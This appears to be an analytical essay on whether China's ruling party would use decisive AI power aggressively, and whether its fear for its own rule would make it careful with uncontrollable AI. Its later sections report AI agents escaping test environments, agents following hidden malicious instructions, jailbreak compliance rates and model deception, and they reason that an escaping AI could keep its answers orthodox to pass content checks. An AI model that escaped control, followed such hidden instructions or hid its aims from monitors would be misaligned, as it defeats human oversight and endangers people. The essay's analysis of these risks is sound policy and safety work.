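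The party would also have a defensive motive. *AI Safety Needs To Get Serious About Chinese Political Culture*, a forum post whose author admits to having only a superficial impression, doubts that China wants global domination "except to the extent" that it removes threats from other expansionist powers. Powerful AI could make that exception cover almost every country, since any of them might build a rival AI and use it to overthrow the party. A frightened party could therefore decide to control data centres and chip factories everywhere, and end up supervising the rest of the world without wanting an empire. An American government with the same lead in AI would have the same reason to disarm China, and could end up in the same position.

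### Neighbours, islands and Taiwan

China has been much stronger than most of its neighbours for decades, so its treatment of them is a better guide to how it would use greater power than its caution towards the United States. On land it has often been accommodating, with India the main exception. Panickssery notes that it has settled almost all its border disputes in central and south-east Asia peacefully, often accepting less than half of the disputed territory. For example, it settled with Tajikistan for about 1,000 of the 28,000 square kilometres it had claimed.

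The party has pushed harder at sea as its navy has grown. Its claim to most of the South China Sea goes back to a map that the previous Chinese government published in the 1940s. From 2013 the party built artificial islands on disputed reefs. Xi said in Washington in 2015 that China did not intend to militarise them, but it later put missiles on some. In 2016 an international tribunal rejected the legal basis for most of the claim, and Beijing ignored the ruling. Chinese ships have since rammed Philippine boats and fired water cannon at them.

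The claim stayed the same, but China used more force to pursue it. According to one of the published replies to Kang and colleagues, Chinese policy in general follows this pattern, with the party taking more risks as its capabilities grow even if its goals have not changed. If so, a party with a decisive advantage would probably take what it already claims before it made new claims.

The largest of these is Taiwan, which the party has never governed. A 2005 Chinese law permits force to prevent the island's formal separation. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *What Does China Want?* calls control of Taiwan the one clear aspiration in Chinese foreign policy, and says much of the military build-up is meant to make an invasion or a blockade possible. It says China would be unlikely to dominate Asia if American protection ended, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would probably build nuclear weapons.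 A decisive advantage in AI might remove that obstacle.

Hong Kong gives the Taiwanese some idea of what to expect. In a 1984 treaty with Britain, China promised that the city would keep its own laws and freedoms for fifty years after 1997. After huge protests in 2019, Beijing imposed a national security law that it has used to jail opposition politicians and close newspapers. Kang and colleagues count Taiwan and Hong Kong among the limited aims of a status quo power. That may reassure people in distant countries such as Brazil, but achieving those aims could still subject millions more people to the party's police.

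### Critics outside China

The party tries to silence its critics far beyond the territory it claims. Hong Kong's security law covers offences that foreigners commit in other countries. Since July 2023 the city's police have offered rewards of up to HK$1 million (about US$128,000) for activists who live in places such as Britain, Canada and the United States. Uyghurs abroad have described calls in which police in Xinjiang mention their relatives. In 2024 a man in New York pleaded guilty over his role in an undeclared Chinese police station in Manhattan.

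Beijing also puts pressure on companies and governments. In October 2019 an executive of the Houston Rockets posted his support for the Hong Kong protesters, and Chinese state television stopped showing NBA games for about a year. In 2021 Lithuania let Taiwan open an office with "Taiwanese" in its name, and Chinese customs soon began blocking Lithuanian goods.

Most foreign critics are safe now because finding and threatening someone in Toronto takes staff and risks a diplomatic quarrel. Powerful AI could identify anonymous critics in any language, find their relatives in China and write the threats. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement has already sought help with reports on operations of this kind. If the party had a decisive advantage, it would also no longer have to worry about diplomatic quarrels. It might then decide what Canadians could say about Xi, even if it left Canada's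 elections and hospitals alone.

### Who buys Chinese surveillance

Critics often accuse the party of exporting its system of government along with its surveillance cameras. An early version of *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, by economists who also studied police AI inside China, counted about 200 Chinese deals to export facial recognition, compared with about 130 American ones. In the 2025 version, Beraja, Kao and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than other countries to import surveillance AI, and more likely to buy it from China. They are especially likely to do so after unrest at home.

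Beraja and colleagues found no such pattern in imports of American AI or of other advanced Chinese technology. So the result does not simply reflect autocracies' preference for Chinese goods. Imports of Chinese surveillance AI also coincided with a wider decline in the quality of the buyers' political institutions.

This doesn't prove that the cameras caused the decline. A president who plans to jail the opposition may buy cameras and weaken the courts in the same year, and would have weakened the courts without the cameras. But the cameras can make a crackdown more effective, as police AI seems to have done in China.

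*Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (2021) reports an older Carnegie Endowment index that found AI surveillance in 51% of advanced democracies but only 37% of closed autocracies. The index counted every country that used the technology, regardless of supplier or purpose, and rich countries can afford more of it. Its results are compatible with the finding that Chinese exports go disproportionately to governments with few courts or newspapers to restrain them.

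Yoo and Mueller, the internet scholars whom Ding cited against Anthropic, doubt that infrastructure spreads the values of the country that built it. The trade data partly support them, because the typical buyer was already undemocratic and bought when it faced a protest. Germany has Chinese cameras and has not become a police state. But Yoo and Mueller's argument is less reassuring for people in weak democracies, where a government undecided about repression may be more tempted by it once the tools are cheap.

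The exports are better evidence of the party's indifference to how buyers use them than of its aims. China's police gave Chinese companies a huge home market, so they would have good products to sell abroad even if nobody in Beijing wanted to spread autocracy. The party could have stopped them from selling to governments that were crushing protests, but it has shown little interest in doing so. If it treated powerful AI the same way, dozens of other rulers might get the means to make their own control permanent.

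### What China offers poorer countries

The party's offers of help are the best evidence for a friendlier view, and the most useful help so far has come from companies. Moonshot and Alibaba publish many of their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download and adapt them. A hospital in Senegal can run such a model without permission from the Chinese government or an American company. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen models have had nearly a billion downloads, and that Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a much lower price.

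This openness may not last. Chatham House cites reports that Chinese agencies had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be allowed to download their models' weights. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* says the laboratories' leaders reported no government pressure to close their models, but suggests these leaders may be overconfident.

The state also offers training. Xi promised 5,000 places in July 2026, and that September the state held a workshop at Peking University for people from 37 countries. According to Global Times' *China to work with all parties to ensure AI delivers sustainable value* (2026), Liu Bin, an assistant foreign minister, warned participants of conflict if "individual countries and a handful of enterprises" monopolised AI. He evidently meant the United States, but his warning would apply equally to a Chinese monopoly.

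China's most ambitious offer is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 countries founded in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua reported that it had 38 founding members by 9 November. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus among the members, but also Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa. No major Western democracy has joined.

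Its powers are modest. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, writes that the treaty limits it to civilian AI. Its tasks are to match countries that need technology with countries that have it, train people, encourage open-source work, and coordinate rules and technical standards. A council of all the members decides by consensus if possible and otherwise by two-thirds of those voting, and two-thirds of the members must attend. If all 38 ratified and only the required 26 attended, 18 votes would be enough to pass a decision. Nothing in the rules Magliveras describes gives China a veto.

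China would have other sources of influence. The headquarters are in Shanghai. Most members have little AI of their own, so they will depend on China for much of what the organisation distributes. Companies and governments can give money on top of members' annual contributions if the council approves.

It is too early to call WAICO a success or a trap, because it had done very little by late 2026. Its treaty takes effect after three ratifications, and China's, on 6 November, was the first. Three days later, China's foreign ministry was still talking about getting the organisation running.

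Cronin, in *How US Can Counter China’s Emerging Tech Trap*, argues that countries that adopt Chinese models, standards and infrastructure together will come to depend on Beijing. Basu (2026), in *China’s Pivot on Global AI*, expects China to use WAICO to get members to agree on positions that they then take to the United Nations. He adds that Chinese models might censor subjects such as the right to protest wherever people use them. The American government's test of Kimi K2 Thinking somewhat weakens that last concern, because the model seldom repeated the party's talking points in languages other than Chinese.

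Basu also wrote in May 2026 that developing countries had not backed China's new institutions. Many of them joined one in July, but he is probably still right that these governments take useful Chinese products, also deal with Europe and the United States, and see some value in human rights safeguards. They can bargain because they have more than one supplier, and they would lose that power if China had a decisive advantage.

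### Telling generosity from influence

An offer can be both generous and self-interested. After the Second World War, the Marshall Plan helped Europe recover and also won the United States allies. A farmer who gets a storm warning from a Chinese system benefits, whatever Beijing hopes to gain. The donor's motive matters when the recipient displeases the donor or stops being useful.

It therefore helps to ask what a country could keep if it quarrelled with Beijing.

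| Offer | What the country could keep | What China could withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Openly released models | Every copy it had already downloaded | Later and stronger versions |
| Training places | The skills of the people who attended | Future places |
| Weather warnings | The local equipment and trained staff | Data, updates and support |
| WAICO membership | Its vote, unless it left | Extra money and Chinese technology |

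Open models do best by this test, because a government cannot recall them. If the party let companies publish weak models but blocked the strongest ones, it would keep its leverage over foreigners when it mattered most. A limit imposed for safety could look similar from outside. The safety reason would be more believable if China still gave other countries reliable access to the restricted models and let them help decide which uses were too dangerous.

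The party has withheld trade benefits from a country that displeased it. In June 2025 China offered to drop its tariffs on goods from 53 African countries, which could help millions of Africans. It left out only Eswatini, a small kingdom in southern Africa, excluding the country's farmers because their government recognises Taiwan.

The weather warnings cost little to share, and people can die without them. If China gave them to a country that recognised Taiwan and asked for nothing in return, that would be better evidence of goodwill than another few thousand training places for friendly countries.

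## Whether the wish to stay in power makes the party careful with dangerous AI

A party that jails people for organising an opposition would presumably not tolerate an AI that ignored its orders. Its wish to stay in power could protect everyone else, because an AI that escaped human control would endanger foreigners as much as the Politburo. This protection wouldn't depend on the party being kind, but its leaders would have to notice the danger in time and be able to stop it.

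### Brakes for the AI

Victor Shih, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, made the argument in a May 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Xi Jinping's paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics*. Shih pointed to a Davos speech by Ding Xuexiang, the Politburo Standing Committee member who oversees science and technology. In Shih's paraphrase, Ding said China should invest in AI but could not go all out without knowing what the brakes were. Shih thinks developing the brakes matters as much to the party as developing the AI.

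He expects the party to put people in every agency and company that uses advanced AI, with the authority to stop it. He told Patel he was "all but certain" that someone at DeepSeek's headquarters can already "pull the plug", because every major Chinese internet company has such a team.

The LessWrong essay of June 2026 built on this interview, which had changed its author's mind. The author reasoned that a party obsessed with its own power would see a data centre full of artificial geniuses as an invasion. So the worse someone thinks of the party's motives, the more they can trust it to keep AI under control. The author contrasted *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast in which American officials step in only after a whistleblower leaks a memo, with China, where officials are already closely involved in the country's AI companies. The author admitted that nobody could stop a rogue AI once it was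 capable enough, so controls would have to work before then.

The essay also offers two signs that the party will accept slower progress in AI. China turned down Nvidia's H200 chips after Washington allowed their sale, and its courts have made it more expensive to replace workers with AI. Both are weak evidence that the party would slow down for safety, because it refused the chips to help Chinese chipmakers and the rulings protect jobs.

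Shih's argument is also narrower than the essay's. He said the party fears that some person or group, possibly inside the party, will use AI to take its power. When Patel asked what would make DeepSeek's staff shut down its AI, Shih's first example was a flood of content about Falun Gong, a spiritual movement the party banned in 1999, spreading faster than censors could stop it. In both cases people are using AI against the party. The essay extends the argument to an AI with goals of its own, which is reasonable but needs separate evidence.

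### What the state has done about loss of control

Chinese regulators have written about AI escaping human control since at least September 2024, when experts working under the Cyberspace Administration published an AI safety framework. The China Media Project (2024) noted that the framework's list of risks included AI trying to seize control from humans. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that the drafters thought future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power.

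The second version, in September 2025, added that AI might make a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the appendix on trustworthy AI put loss of control near the top. The drafters also wanted developers to exclude sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from training. Alibaba, Huawei and leading research laboratories contributed, so at least some people in the companies that build the models know about these concerns.

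The third version appeared in September 2026, in English and Chinese. According to Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, its drafters warned of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and asked for vigilance about whether this could exceed human control. She thinks they were clearly aiming at Western readers. But the 2024 and 2025 versions contain similar warnings, so the drafters did not invent the concern to reach foreign readers.

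All three frameworks are guidance, but the state has also taken some more practical steps. In May 2026 regulators issued guidelines on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Under these, developers should improve how they detect, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. The five-year plan of March 2026 includes a risk management system for the whole life cycle of AI, with safety monitoring and emergency response, according to The Star's *China's five-year plan emphasises 'orderly' AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026). On 3 November 2026 the national economic planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards that also cover the whole life cycle.

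Chinese authorities have added AI to the National Emergency Response Plan, alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to a Wall Street Journal report reposted in Slashdot's *China Is Worried AI Threatens Party Rule*. Chinese emergency management has four phases (prevent, warn, respond and recover). The first two matter most for AI, since recovery may be impossible after a superintelligence escapes. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) compares prevention to fire-resistant building codes, and compares measures that only limit damage to fire escapes. Its abstract says officials were still developing specific ways to prevent and warn of AI disasters in 2025. The paper suggests that China borrow from the safety policies of foreign AI companies, which test a model for dangerous abilities before release and decide in advance what to do if they find any.

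The strongest statement of the danger so far is in Qiushi's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (16 November 2026), an essay under the byline Qing Yuan. Qing Yuan writes that the most advanced models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and could even threaten human survival. Qiushi's website repeated the passage eleven days later in a shorter article.

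According to jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. jacquesthibs adds that some people may read it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that some Chinese readers understand the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress.

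The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay. Qing Yuan also writes about faked recordings of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, autonomous weapons and the gap between rich and poor countries. Qing Yuan proposes laws, monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans, the same four remedies that Xi listed in Shanghai in July, but doesn't propose slowing AI development. The essay recommends that international cooperation start with less sensitive subjects such as weather warnings and disaster relief, which would leave runaway AI for later.

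Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences went further in an interview with People's Daily, the party's own newspaper. He said it would be better to slow down a little and make safety solid than to lead humanity into irreversible danger. He also doubted that today's main training method, in which people rate a model's answers, would work on a superintelligence. China Daily published an English version under the heading "Better slow than sorry" in *Superintelligence development* (2026). Zeng doesn't make policy, but editors at People's Daily probably wouldn't have published the interview if the leadership considered the idea disloyal.

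### Which AI the party is afraid of

An AI that helps the party's critics and an AI that escapes everyone's control are different dangers. A chatbot that writes a leaflet about the 1989 Tiananmen protests when asked is doing what its user wants, and the party objects to the user's aim. An AI that escapes control by copying itself to a foreign server to avoid being switched off might never mention the protests.

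| Measure | Legal force | What it mostly guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Registration and test questions for chatbots | Registration is compulsory for public services that could sway opinion | Forbidden content, discrimination and bad advice |
| Labels on AI-made text, images and video | Compulsory | Rumours, fraud and anonymous criticism |
| Three safety frameworks | Guidance | Many risks, including escape |
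| Guidelines on AI agents | Guidance for developers | Accidents, hacking and agents that act improperly |
| National Emergency Response Plan | Instructions to officials | Any large AI emergency |

The rules with the most force mostly concern the content AI produces. The 31 risks in the national standard for chatbots do not include a model resisting shutdown or copying itself. In a three-month campaign, the authorities removed 960,000 pieces of AI-made content they considered illegal or harmful, according to the report reposted by Slashdot. Some of that was surely fraud or pornography, but no campaign of similar size has tested whether models try to evade their operators. Chen Yixin, the security minister, likewise put political security first and did not include models escaping control in his list of risks.

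So far, Chinese measures mostly address AI that people could use against the party or against each other. The fear of AI escaping everyone's control is more recent and has led mostly to guidance. This could change quickly if the AI law officials are preparing requires tests for loss of control.

Some censorship measures would also help the state control dangerous AI. Staff who can shut down a chatbot for spreading forbidden content can also shut it down for hacking a bank, and the state could use its registry of AI services to find out who runs a dangerous model. But to catch an AI trying to escape, staff would need to monitor actions such as opening accounts or copying files, which censors don't see when they read what a model writes. An AI that planned to escape would have good reason to keep its political answers orthodox, so it could pass the content tests.

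Some Chinese experts consider the two dangers together. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote on the cyberspace regulator's website that the 2025 framework should protect national security, social stability and long-term survival, according to China Daily. Party officials would probably agree, since they regard their rule as the basis of stability, but they would still have to choose where to put their best inspectors.

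### What Chinese laboratories do about safety

If fear of losing power made the party careful, we would expect Chinese companies to be testing their models for dangerous behaviour. Anthropic, which competes with these companies, reported in May 2026 that only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of the previous year, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. The laboratories may have run tests they didn't publish, and they have to test public chatbots to register them. But those compulsory tests leave out the most dangerous abilities, and outsiders can't check unpublished results.

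Anthropic also cites a test of DeepSeek's R1-0528 model by CAISI, an American government centre. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's safety training, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models it tested.

This is a bad result, but a model that helps anyone who asks for a cyberattack is showing too much obedience, which is a different problem from escape. CAISI's hijacking tests are closer to the question of control. CAISI gave AI agents ordinary tasks and hid malicious instructions in the material they had to read. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow the hidden instructions, for example by sending phishing emails. A party worried about hostile forces taking over its AI should find that alarming.

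CAISI published these results in September 2025, and Chinese companies have released many models since. According to Anthropic, an independent assessment in April 2026 found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests about weapons of mass destruction far more often than leading American models. In August 2026 Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3, escaped a testing environment made by Britain's AI Security Institute, The Straits Times reported. Thorbecke attributes the finding to Frontier Security, an American company that was testing the model's hacking skills. An American developer had a failure at least as serious in July, when an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

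Moonshot seems to have become more careful about misuse. Before it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, and companies rarely give up ability for the sake of safety. But the new model still scored far above its predecessor's 33%, and Moonshot published the new model's weights in November, so other people can train the missing knowledge back in.

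The evidence on deception is somewhat better for the Chinese companies. The LessWrong essay cites a comparison of open models in which Zhipu's GLM-5 had the lowest rate of deception, 14.5%, while two OpenAI models had rates of about 47% and 59%. Those two were not OpenAI's best models, so the comparison is weak evidence of any difference between the two countries. But it counts against the idea that censorship has already made Chinese models unusually deceptive in general.

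Chinese developers are aware of the risks. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, co-wrote a recent paper that calls the behaviour of AI agents "untrustworthy", Thorbecke writes. But some companies are working towards AI that improves itself, which is how most people expect an intelligence explosion to start. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs.

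The companies' record is some evidence against the idea that the party's fear makes Chinese AI safe. If the party feared uncontrolled AI as much as it fears Falun Gong, it would make companies show that they had tested a powerful model for escape before releasing it. The party may not have thought Chinese models were strong enough to need such a rule. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, has suggested that Chinese developers may have to speed up before they can "also feel the risks" that worry Americans. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable.

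### Whether bad news would reach the top

To stop a dangerous model, the party's leaders would need to hear about it quickly. Shih thinks experts have many ways to inform them. Scholars who lecture to the Politburo have told him that the leaders' questions afterwards are unscripted. But he also told Patel that the party will choose a worse result to keep its power, for example if a better one would make scientists more independent. He summarized the party's reasoning as "Some people die, whatever."

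The first weeks of COVID-19 show how this can work in an emergency. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built an electronic system that let hospitals report dangerous diseases directly to Beijing, so that local officials could not hide them. In late December 2019, doctors in Wuhan began seeing patients with unexplained pneumonia. Hospitals left the reporting to local health officials instead of using the system as intended. On 30 December, Li Wenliang, an eye doctor, warned former classmates in a private chat group. Police summoned him four days later and made him sign a statement that he had spread false information. For nearly two weeks in January, while the city and the province held their annual political meetings, local officials announced no new cases.

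Beijing already knew enough to be worried. On 14 January the head of the National Health Commission told provincial officials in a closed teleconference that the outbreak was the most severe challenge since SARS, according to documents obtained by the Associated Press. The public did not learn until 20 January that the disease was spreading between people. In the meantime, tens of thousands of families in one Wuhan neighbourhood had gathered for a banquet. The leaders then acted forcefully, sealing off Wuhan, a city of 11 million people, on 23 January with a few hours' notice. Li died of the virus in February, and party investigators later found that the police had been wrong to reprimand him.

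The party could probably act just as forcefully against a rogue AI. It could order every large data centre in the country to shut down, and few companies would dare to refuse. But it might give the order too late. In January 2020 it delayed for about three weeks, and an AI copying itself might need only hours to spread.

General warnings reach the top more easily than particular ones because they don't embarrass anyone. A professor can tell the Politburo that AI might one day deceive its makers, but an engineer who finds that a company's most important model is already doing so has to report a failure by his boss, and perhaps by the officials who backed the project. If Xi has praised the company, the report is also awkward for everyone who passes it on. Shih says that in the small groups where Xi now makes most decisions, nearly everyone else ranks below him and nobody would dare to disagree.

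Automatic monitoring of a data centre's logs could help, since it wouldn't rely on people who might hide problems to protect their careers. But the disease-reporting system was also supposed to bypass local officials, who still found a way to control what it received. Outside inspectors would be a better safeguard if a company could not choose or dismiss them. Chinese standards let developers commission safety assessments from third parties, but regulators have not proposed independent monitors inside the laboratories, The Straits Times reported in September 2026.

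American companies can also hide bad news, but an American engineer could take a warning to the press. An engineer in China who did that would be in Li's position.

### When caution has a price

The party's wish to stay in power gives it reason to fear an AI it can't control, but also to fear falling behind the United States. Shih says winning this competition is very important to Xi personally. According to the report reposted by Slashdot, people familiar with the government's thinking say it doesn't want to regulate so much that China becomes a second-rate power in AI. Thorbecke writes that Beijing has dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and sees calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back.

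A made-up example shows how these fears could conflict. Suppose the party's leaders think there is a 10% chance that AI will escape control and end their rule, and a 5% chance that a stronger United States will end it. Waiting a year for better safety research would cut the first risk to 5% but raise the second to 12%. The delay would therefore raise their total risk from about 15% to about 17%, so they decide not to wait. Most other people in the world would prefer the delay, because an escaped AI might kill them and a change of government in Beijing would not.

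If the United States waited too, the second danger would stay at 5% and the total would fall to about 10%. Self-interest would then lead the leaders to wait, which is also what everyone else wanted. The argument from self-interest is therefore much stronger when China's rivals are also slowing down, or when the leaders think escape is so likely that falling behind hardly matters.

China and America have made a little progress towards such an agreement. After one meeting in 2026, Xi and President Trump set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Thorbecke doubts its value, because it would be used after something had gone wrong, and because Beijing declined an American call on a crisis line during the spy-balloon dispute of 2023. On 20 November, the day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. His treasury secretary said they had also agreed that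 humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's published record of the meeting gives few details, according to jacquesthibs.

The party's self-interest would protect people least against an AI that it had come to rely on. The party can easily switch off a company's chatbot because it loses little by doing so. But if an AI ran the surveillance, commanded the drones and warned Xi of plots, switching it off would expose him to the rivals it had been holding back. If an engineer reported that this system was hiding something, Xi would have to weigh a danger he might not understand against the threat from rivals, which he has feared for his whole career.
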